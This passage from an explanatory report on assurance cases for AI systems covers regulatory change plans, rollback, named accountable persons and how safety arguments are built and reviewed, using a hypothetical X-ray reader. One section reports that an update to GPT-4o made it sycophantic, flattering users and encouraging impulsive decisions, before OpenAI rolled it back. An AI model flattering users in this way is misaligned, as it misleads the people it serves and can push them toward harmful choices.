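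Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training and checked that it did no worse than the previous version in any of the chosen subgroups.

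Few manufacturers have adopted predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the plans' public records covered all four elements the researchers looked for: the planned changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. That paper covered far fewer devices per year, which may explain much of the difference. Dabek and colleagues could not identify why most manufacturers go without a plan.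 Some may see little benefit in committing to tests years in advance.

The guidance also suits AI with a fixed task and countable errors, such as an X-ray reader, better than generative systems, which may produce free text that other AI models grade. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA has set no validation thresholds for such AI judges. The agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative devices suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks after a change, but does not specify what evidence they need for a change that an AI judge selected.

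### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule with much less detail. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan at the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications.

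*Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of periodic retraining for which the provider has defined the allowed updates and the expected shifts in performance. An update with effects beyond those limits may still require reassessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define the limits, and that EU medical device law has no direct equivalent. The supplier of the hypothetical X-ray reader could write "yearly retraining to maintain accuracy" and argue that this plan covered almost any update. It would be up to the notified body to demand test sizes and pass marks like FDA's.

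The rule also affects customers. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. If the hypothetical hospital group retrained the reader on its own films outside the supplier's plan, it could take on the supplier's legal duties.

### Keeping the assurance case current

An update can make an assurance case out of date even when the authority has agreed to the change. After retraining, the error counts in the hypothetical case come from a model that is no longer in use. DNV's *AssuranceOps* recommends revisiting the case at every release and whenever a problem or new evidence appears. DNV sells assurance services, so it benefits from frequent revisions, but without them the case would no longer describe the system in use.

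*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching monitors to individual claims. A monitor reopens its claim when an assumption fails or when confidence in the claim falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. Engineers then collect the records of what changed and classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. They renew the evidence for invalid and uncertain claims, taking account of its cost and the claim's importance for safety. In the hypothetical X-ray case, a new scanner model would reopen the claim that current films resemble the test films, but not the claim about checking patients' ages.

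So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first stage, which regenerates parts of the argument when the design or its verification results change. They demonstrated it on an imagined robot that inspects nuclear stores. They cite earlier research that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone. Nirujan and colleagues also found that existing tools rarely connect monitoring signals, responsible people and compliance evidence in one loop. Software can already block a release when a required test result is missing or below its threshold, but someone still has to judge whether the result supports the claim.

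### When rollback fails

Rollback is attractive because the old version already has an approval and a record of use. FDA's long list of questions for manufacturers includes only one about rollback, on whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version. Manufacturers need to answer it carefully because a rollback restores only the software, not the conditions in which it is used.

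A rollback may fail because conditions have changed so much that the old version works no better than the new one. Data formats may also have changed, so that the old version cannot open the images that scanners now produce, or the hospital's record system cannot read its reports. The staff who once did the work may have left or lost practice, so they can no longer serve as a fallback when needed. A rollback also does not correct wrong reports that patients have already received, so someone has to find those films and read them again.

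Suppose the supplier installs version 2 of the hypothetical X-ray reader on 25 March. On 1 April, the manufacturer of scanner model A updates the scanner's software. The update smooths the images and blurs small nodules, but it leaves the version number in the image file unchanged, so the domain check lets the films through. Model A produces 2,800 of the 7,000 films inside the domain each month. The AI cleared 1,600 of these a month before the update and clears 1,880 after it. This raises the share of all films inside the domain that it clears from 57% to 61%, which sets off the drift alarm at the end of April.

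Version 2 is the obvious suspect because it is new. But if the AI now misses disease in 1% of the model A films it clears, a rollback followed by a month of waiting for better figures would send about 19 more patients home with a wrong report. The group can find the cause faster by running both versions on 1,000 model A films from before the scanner update and 1,000 from after it:

| Hypothetical share of films cleared | Before the scanner update | After the scanner update |
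|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 57% | 66% |
| Version 2 | 57% | 67% |

Both versions clear many more films after the update, so the change in the images is the likely cause. If version 2 were the cause, it would have behaved differently from version 1 on the older films as well. This test takes only hours of computing, and radiologists don't have to read any films for it. They would then read a sample of the additional cleared films to find out how many show disease.

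Neither version is safe on the new images, so the only safe response is for radiologists to read every film from model A. This adds 1,600 films a month to their usual 6,000. The 400 they re-read as a check bring the total to 8,000, the most they can manage, so the group needs outside readers to re-read the 1,880 model A films that the AI cleared in April. The group could ask the manufacturer to reverse the scanner update, but that might take weeks and could undo security fixes.

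The hospital group would also have to continue human reading until a retrained version could go into service. If the change plan first requires 3,000 model A films cleared without a miss, collecting them will take about two months, on top of the time the supplier needs for retraining. A fallback planned for only a few days would be too short.

### GPT-4o, Cruise and Waymo

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that its answers flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

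The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

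The rollback worked because OpenAI had replaced the previous version only days earlier, and little around it had changed since. Before release, automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. FDA's impact assessment is meant to address this kind of interaction. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behavioural problems based on a tester's judgement, even when the measurements look good.

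A fallback manoeuvre was partly at fault in an accident involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here it made her injuries worse.

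California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said that Cruise had at first shown officials video only up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. In August, after a collision with a fire engine, the department had asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software. An authority that depends on the company for its evidence can act only as fast as the company reports what happened, so a trigger should require the company to hand over complete records, including what happened after the first error.

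Waymo's first fix for how its cars respond to stopped school buses was not enough. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, and a video spread. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated its software by 17 November, eight weeks after the incident, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. This kind of recall is a legal step, and the cars receive the new software remotely.

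By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had reported about 20 illegal passes, some of which happened after Waymo had told the district about software changes. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined. No child had been hurt in these incidents, and Waymo's overall crash record was good. But the district was asking for a temporary restriction of the ODD by time of day, which would have protected children while Waymo checked whether its fix worked.

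All the cars in a fleet can share the same faulty software, so one defect can require hundreds or thousands of them to stop at once. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary (2026), the European Commission proposed on 2 October 2026 to add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the new UN rules on automated driving. It also proposed that findings from vehicles in service should lead explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval. These are candidate amendments for the next phase of work, and manufacturers do not yet have to follow them.

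A British paper from the same month points out that the UN texts do not provide for reactivating a system after a fault has cleared. The hypothetical hospital group should set its own condition for restarting the AI before it needs one, because the pressure to switch it back on will grow with the backlog of unread films.

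## Naming the people who answer for the system

The response plan for the hypothetical X-ray reader lists only job titles. A title does not help if the post is vacant when the alarm occurs, or if its holder has never seen the plan. An assurance case therefore needs to name accountable persons, who have the duty, authority and resources to keep the system within its approved case.

The hospital group and its supplier could be liable for harm whether or not they named anybody. But courts settle liability after the harm, often years later, and the organisation or its insurer pays. Until then, everyone inside the organisation can assume that somebody else is checking the figures. A named person has to act before there is a claim and has something personal to lose by not acting. The authority also knows whom to call. The organisation should remain liable as well, because a hospital that could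 discharge its duty by dismissing one manager would have little reason to give that manager any staff.

### Blame at the controls

When nobody has settled responsibility in advance, it tends to fall on whoever was nearest the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

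One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and the operators, misled by the readings they had, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Yet managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

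Elish also discusses the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors never charged Uber. She bore some blame, since police believed she had been streaming a television show, but Uber had designed a job in which a person must watch a machine for hours and react within seconds.

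Elish chose famous accidents and looked mainly at American press coverage, so her essay cannot establish how often this happens. Her point about certification is more useful for anyone writing an assurance case. Under the American standards she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the aircraft then crashes, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A safety case that lists "the operator takes over" as its fallback, without evidence that operators can, exposes them to the same blame.

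Blame can also be divided among so many people that nobody bears it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and one of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish uses the same machine as a counterexample to her own idea, because the technicians escaped the blame. They had no way to see the fault, and by the time the public heard of it, investigators had traced it to the manufacturer's software. But even with the technicians cleared, it remained hard to say which of the manufacturer's many programmers and executives were responsible.

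### What an accountable person needs

According to Elish, the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to fix it. An accountable person without that information and authority is a scapegoat.

Accountable persons need to see the indicators for themselves, including the counts behind them. A monthly summary of the hypothetical X-ray reader's overall miss rate would hide a problem confined to one scanner, and the department that writes the summary might prefer to keep that problem hidden. Accountable persons also need the power to stop the system without asking someone whose budget depends on it.

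Time promised for this work is easily taken away. If a radiologist needs two minutes per film, re-reading 400 cleared films a month takes more than 13 hours, not counting time spent investigating alarms. A lead radiologist with a full clinical workload would have to do it in the evenings or skip it.

The person who stops the system also needs protection, because some stops will prove unnecessary. Even if the hypothetical reader performs exactly as claimed, it will occasionally miss three cases in a month by chance, and the duty radiologist will then be obliged to switch off automatic clearing. If the group reprimands that radiologist for the backlog, the next one will look for reasons to wait. The case should therefore state that nobody faces discipline for stopping the system in good faith. Anyone who overrules a stop should have to record their name and reasons.

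The National Health Service (NHS) in England has "Freedom to Speak Up guardians", whom staff can approach with concerns. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out plans for a registry to help workers find their guardian. James Titcombe, who heads Patient Safety Watch, says the government also plans powers to bar senior leaders who silence whistleblowers. These measures are mainly for people who report a danger, so someone who has already switched the system off will depend more on the hospital's own promise.

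### Companies and individuals under the UK Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides corporate responsibility between two roles. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. For journeys with nobody in charge in the vehicle, ministers may also license operators, which must detect and respond to problems on the way. Both must be reputable, financially sound and competent. A public register will show which entity answers for each vehicle.

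Ministers may then require either company to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for the information it gives the government. The main offence is giving false or misleading safety-relevant information, or failing to give safety-relevant information that the law requires. Information is safety-relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel.

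| Who | When they are guilty | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It gives false safety information or withholds what it must provide | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence |
| The nominated individual | The company does so while this person is responsible for the information | The individual personally took all reasonable precautions to prevent it |
| A senior manager | The manager consents to the company's offence or connives in it | No special defence, but prosecutors must prove the manager's part |

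The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 if the missing or false information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. For example, the higher maximum could apply if a company hid tests in which its cars failed to notice cyclists at dusk, and one of the cars later killed a cyclist at dusk. Individuals could apparently face this aggravated offence too, since it applies to anyone guilty of the basic one.

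The nominated individual faces the greatest legal risk. Prosecutors do not have to show that this person knew about the false information, and the company's diligence is no excuse, so the individual could be convicted even if the company had a good defence. This gives the individual a strong reason to demand direct access to test results and crash records before accepting the job.

However, this person answers for what the company tells the government, not for how the cars drive. The Act does not require the individual to be senior or to have any power to stop a fleet. Ministers describe the scheme as a "duty of candour", according to the trade publication TaxiPoint, and the description is fair. The scheme would deter a company from showing officials only the first part of a crash video, as California's regulator accused Cruise of doing in 2023, but it would not affect a company that honestly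 reported mediocre software. These provisions were not yet in force in the official text as of June 2026.

### Clinical safety officers

The NHS in England requires a named clinician with training in digital safety, called a clinical safety officer, to assess the risks of health software. This applies to manufacturers under the standard DCB0129 and to organisations that use the software under DCB0160. Each assessment results in a safety case. A manufacturer can reuse its case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own because the risks depend on how it uses the software.

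This goes further than ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. According to NHS guidance, ISO 14971 requires an appropriate clinician to take part but does not require a clinical safety officer, and it lets manufacturers keep most of their risk documents private. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must give the hospital its safety case report, so the hospital's officer can at least read the manufacturer's argument.

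Compliance with the two standards is poor. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital products. Where the organisations gave assurance data, about 70% of deployments had no documented assurance under either standard, and only 17% had both safety cases. The counts are rough, since hospital trusts reported totals ranging from three products to 1,115. A missing document also does not prove that nobody considered the risks, but the gap is far too large to be explained by poor filing.

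Workload is probably part of the reason. The average trust reported 107 deployments. If each local assessment took one officer ten working days, assessing them all would take that officer nearly five years, and many of the products would have changed by then. Also, no central body monitors compliance. In NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, focus groups called the existing compliance mechanisms insufficient and listed AI governance among the critical gaps.

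NHS England says that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them legal requirements. Parliament has since created a duty to comply that can apply to future versions, and has extended it to IT suppliers. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

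### Accountable managers in aviation and finance

A clinical safety officer can identify a danger but may have no money to fix it. Aviation addresses this by giving responsibility to someone who controls the budget. European rules require an airline to appoint an accountable manager, often the chief executive, with the authority to ensure that the company can finance all its activities and carry them out to the required standard. If a safety manager recommends grounding an aircraft, someone else must be able to accept the cost of the cancelled flights.

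European airlines already had accountable managers in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish describes how American news reports still concentrated on the pilots. Having an accountable manager does not protect pilots from blame unless investigators also examine the decisions made above them, such as how quickly to replace a faulty part.

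British finance has a more detailed system. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank or other regulated firm has a written statement of responsibilities. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, if the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager for not taking the steps regulators could reasonably expect. The regulator has to prove this failure, whereas the nominated individual under the vehicle law has to prove their own diligence.

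No senior manager has a prescribed responsibility for AI, so each firm must allocate it. The recruitment firm FD Capital, in *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, describes the decision not to create a dedicated AI role as settled. At a bank that uses AI to approve loans, the heads of lending, technology and risk could each believe that one of the others is responsible for the model.

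Managers also complain that they do not know how much assurance would be enough. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer, objected that these shed little light on what the FCA expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In November the FCA reminded firms that use AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

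An assurance case could supply some of the missing detail. If the firm and the regulator have agreed in advance on indicators, thresholds and time limits, they have largely defined what a reasonable manager should have noticed and how soon the manager should have acted.

### Roles for the hypothetical X-ray reader

The hypothetical hospital group could combine these models. Its case would list names, telephone numbers and deputies, whereas the table gives only job titles.

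| Duty | Hypothetical holder | What the holder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Own the case | Medical director | A budget for outside readers, and authority over radiology and IT |
| Watch the indicators | Lead radiologist for the system | Protected hours and direct access to the counts |
| Order a rollback at night | Head of radiology, or the deputy on call | A tested earlier version and an engineer on call at the supplier |
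| Sign a retrained version | Supplier's safety officer, then the group's clinical safety officer | All test results, including failed attempts, and the right to refuse |
| Report to the authority | Director of patient safety | Access to the records without going through radiology |

A rollback at night would be rare, because the duty radiologist can switch off automatic clearing until tests show which version is at fault. The director of patient safety reports to the authority, rather than the radiology department, because the department benefits from the time the AI saves and might be slow to report bad news. The case should also include a plan for vacant posts. For example, automatic clearing might stop if the case has had no owner for a week.

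The medical director owns the assurance case and the duty radiologist operates the system. This is a good way to avoid a moral crumple zone, where blame falls on someone who had little control over the system. The medical director accepted the operating limits, thresholds and staffing, so an inquiry into a missed cancer would start with those decisions. The duty radiologist would answer only for following the plan that night. This separation works only if the medical director actually controls the budget. If the group named a junior radiologist as owner instead, the blame would still fall on someone with little control.

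Naming a responsible person only partly solves the problem of many hands. In the hypothetical scanner update that blurred small nodules, the scanner's manufacturer changed the images but not the version number, the hospital's technicians installed the update, the AI's supplier had written a check that relied on the version number, and the medical director had approved that check. Each of them did something fairly ordinary. Naming the medical director means that somebody has to find the affected patients and have their scans read again, which matters most to those patients. But it would be unfair to treat the director as the sole cause, and the director has no power over the scanner's manufacturer.

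The group can narrow this gap by contractually requiring every supplier, including the scanner's manufacturer, to name someone who must warn the medical director before changing anything that affects the images. The case could also name an owner for each main claim so that, for example, one person has to confirm every month that the films still resemble those in the tests. Some failures will still fall between two people's duties, and the medical director should have to investigate those even when no single person caused them.

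## Assembling the argument and having it reviewed

By this stage the hypothetical hospital group has a table of operating limits, a set of alarms, a change plan and a list of named people. An approving authority could read all four and still not know why the group thinks they make the X-ray reader safe enough. The group has to connect them in one argument, and someone outside the group has to look for flaws in it.

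### Two ways to set out an argument

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The reader clears only films inside its domain |
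| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the author splits a goal into smaller ones | Treat separately each way in which a patient with serious disease could receive a normal report |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The report on 6,300 cleared test films |
| Context | Rounded box | Information needed to interpret a goal or strategy | The table of operating limits |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Image files contain the correct date of birth |
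| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for accepting a goal or strategy | Why one miss per 1,000 films is a suitable limit |

Solid arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it. Hollow arrows link goals and strategies to their context, assumptions and justifications.

The main alternative to GSN is claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), which comes from the British company Adelard. In CAE, the argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, whereas a GSN strategy only describes how the author has divided the goal. The choice of notation matters less than the content of the argument, since, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club points out, drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

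Authors normally build an assurance case from the top down. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, starts with the example claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". He first defines which pump he means, what counts as routine use and what "adequately safe" requires. He then splits the claim by hazard, into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. He would split each of these again until evidence could support each resulting claim directly.

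Hawkins also separates three kinds of argument. The risk argument contains only what bears directly on how harm could happen. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust a particular step or piece of evidence, such as the competence of the testers. An operational argument covers what people do once the system is running. Mixing them tends to produce long documents in which the central reasoning is hard to find.

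### A claim tree for the hypothetical X-ray reader

The tree below has 11 claims. The operating limits supply the context for all of them.

| No. | Hypothetical claim | Supports | Evidence or smaller claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within its domain, the reader misses no more serious disease than radiologists would on the same films | (top claim) | Claims 2, 3, 7, 8 and 11 |
| 2 | The reader clears only films inside its domain | 1 | Trials with children's films, side views, an unlisted scanner and knees |
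| 3 | It misses at most one critical finding per 1,000 films it clears | 1 | Claims 4, 5 and 6 |
| 4 | In the test, the panel found at most two misses among 6,300 cleared films | 3 | Error counts |
| 5 | The panel's answers show which patients had disease (**weakest inference**) | 3 | The panel's records |
| 6 | The test films resemble those the hospitals take now | 3 | Record of how the group picked the films; monthly drift figures |
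| 7 | On the films the reader clears, radiologists would miss at least one critical finding per 1,000 | 1 | Radiologists' errors on the test films |
| 8 | If the miss rate rises fivefold, the group will usually stop the reader within three months | 1 | Claims 9 and 10 |
| 9 | Re-reading 400 cleared films a month will usually reveal such a rise within three months | 8 | Alarm calculations; films with known disease added in secret |
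| 10 | The named people can stop automatic clearing within an hour and have every film read | 8 | Rota, rehearsal records, contract with outside readers |
| 11 | No retrained version clears a film until it has passed the tests in the change plan | 1 | The plan and all test results, including failures |

Claims 5 and 6 would go in Hawkins's confidence argument because they concern whether the test is trustworthy. Claims 8 to 11 are operational and introduce the indicators, the named people and the change plan.

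The weakest inference is from the panel's answers to the patients' true condition. The panel looks at the same images as the AI, so it may overlook the same faint shadows. With two misses in 6,300 films, the 95% upper bound is one per 1,000, which just meets claim 3. But if the panel recognises only half of the AI's misses, the bound doubles to two per 1,000 and claim 3 fails. Because the test films are old, the group can check the panel's answers against the diagnoses patients received in the year after their films were taken. This follow-up will miss some cases, so some doubt will remain.

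### What a reviewer does

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance divides a review into steps, starting with the easiest. The reviewer identifies the main claims and the reasoning that connects them, then looks for structural faults, such as circular reasoning, unsupported claims and evidence with no apparent purpose. Next, the reviewer asks for any missing explanations. Judging whether the argument is strong enough is worthwhile only after these steps. Reviewers who cannot find the argument should send the case back, because otherwise they end up reconstructing it for the applicant.

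To judge the argument's strength, the reviewer checks that each piece of evidence supports the author's actual claim and not just a similar one. Claim 7 in the hypothetical tree needs this check because the AI clears only films that it finds clearly normal, and these are probably easier than average for people too. Suppose that radiologists missed ten critical findings in 7,000 test films, or 1.4 per 1,000, but that only two of the ten were among the 4,000 films the AI cleared. On those films the radiologists' rate was 0.5 per 1,000. An AI that missed one per 1,000 would have twice their error rate on the same films, although the group could truthfully report that the radiologists' overall rate was higher than the AI's.

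The reviewer also looks for defeaters by asking whether the evidence covers the whole claim and whether two apparently separate pieces of evidence share a flaw. For example, if members of the expert panel also re-read films after approval, the same blind spot would affect both the original test and the alarm meant to catch its errors. Narrow margins can also reveal defeaters. If the AI passed a test with exactly two misses, the most allowed, it would have failed had one more doubtful film been counted as a miss, so the reviewer should ask to see the doubtful films.

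The reviewer should also test the assumptions. If the case assumes that dates of birth in the image files are correct, the reviewer can compare a few hundred with the hospital's records. Finally, the reviewer checks that the evidence exists, that competent people produced it, and that it contains few mistakes. If the case refers to a log in which all hazards have been resolved, somebody has to read the log to confirm that they have been.

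*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) calls for an argument that lets an assessor examine each claim and its evidence separately, without retesting the whole system. It lists UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, among the first AI safety standards to require such an argument. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the case, which is important because the developers have usually spent years becoming convinced that the product works.

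### Templates and the tender evaluation case

Most organisations have never written an assurance case for AI, so templates could save them time and help them avoid missing claims they might otherwise forget. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues at Australia's national science agency published a set that classifies claims, arguments and evidence and combines them into four patterns. The patterns cover hazards that only testing reveals, comparisons where nobody knows the right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on numerical thresholds. In the pattern for changing systems, the claim that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update is supported by the change procedure, a comparison with the previous version, and indicators that have stayed within their limits.

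The researchers tried the comparison pattern on a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. The claim was that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and human reviewers gave inconsistent results 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The researchers concluded that the system can be safely adopted because the difference is small and 2.8% is below a preset limit of 5%.

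This evidence supports a much narrower claim than the researchers made. It measures whether two reviewers agree, and both can agree on the wrong bidder. The researchers report measuring fairness too, but they give no figures for it. The sample is also small. If the percentages refer to whole tenders, the AI's advantage is less than half a tender, and six disagreements in 200 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, which is above the limit. The template did not prevent the gap between claim and evidence, but it put the two side by side, where a reviewer can see the gap.

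### Assurance 2.0 and residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Authors may connect claims in only five ways. They can split a claim into parts, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, make a vague claim precise, calculate one value from others, or link a claim to evidence. If a step is valid only under certain conditions, authors state those conditions as side claims, which need their own support. Wherever possible, the reasoning must be deductive, so that the parent claim has to be true if the smaller claims are. In the hypothetical X-ray case, the author replaces a claim about today's films with one about test films, so the method would require claim 6, that the two sets of films resemble each other. In an ordinary diagram, the author could easily leave that claim out.

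The method also requires authors to search for defeaters and record how they handled each one. They can answer a defeater with evidence, change the system, or narrow the claim. Any defeater they cannot remove remains as a residual doubt, which the authority has to accept if it approves the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses an example from a cyberattack case, the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. If a serious doubt about such a claim remains, the whole case fails.

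The aim is an indefeasible argument. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) defines this as one whose developers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. This is a useful ideal, but no case for a learned system will reach it soon, since nobody can list everything that might confuse a neural network. A record of the defeaters is still valuable. If the hypothetical group recorded only three, the authority would suspect that the group had not searched thoroughly.

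### Putting numbers on confidence

An authority deciding whether to approve a system will want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can give a meaningful figure. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) is one attempt to calculate it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

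The hypothetical claim tree, in which eight claims rest directly on evidence, shows the difficulty. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the eight. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95⁸, or 66%. If they can only be false together, for instance because the same careless team produced all the evidence, the chance is 95%. If at most one can be false, it is 60%. Nobody knows how the possible errors are related, and the 95% is itself a guess. Few researchers have tested whether the results of such calculations predict anything.

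Another approach is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which "8|10" means that eight of ten defeaters have been resolved. The count is easy to understand but gives every defeater the same weight. An applicant at 8|10 could reach 98|100 by adding and resolving 90 trivial defeaters, while the two serious ones stayed open.

Probability works better for single pieces of evidence. Assurance 2.0 lets authors ask how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. An X-ray reader that misses one critical finding in 5,000 cleared films has an 87% chance of passing the hypothetical 6,300-film test, and one that misses one in 1,000 has a 5% chance. A pass is therefore about 17 times as likely from the better reader, which makes it strong evidence. A letter of praise from the supplier's other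 customers would be about as likely in either case, so it is weak evidence.

The approving authority could reasonably require numbers for statistical claims, such as the miss rate, and reasons in words for the rest. It would still have to decide how much doubt is too much. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to its users. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which builds on the same ideas, treats calculating confidence as a research topic and expects many judgements to be no more precise than "adequate".

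### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct, most probably after overflowing during in-flight refuelling. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

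The report's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by all three organisations involved. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It had listed the fire hazard from the duct as number H73 but had not properly assessed it, and left it both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

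The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod put a fairly junior person in charge of the project. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and it later classified H73 as "Tolerable". The defence technology company QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

Almost everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A similar duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which should have made them reconsider. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in the safety case and that few of them knew it existed. The case, which had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, also never dealt with the lack of a fire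 suppression system in the compartment where the fire started.

A reviewer who counted the unresolved entries in the hazard log would have found these errors in an afternoon, without a better notation. Haddon-Cave saw diagrams yards long and warned that complexity gives false comfort. He wanted operators to help write short, plain documents called "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

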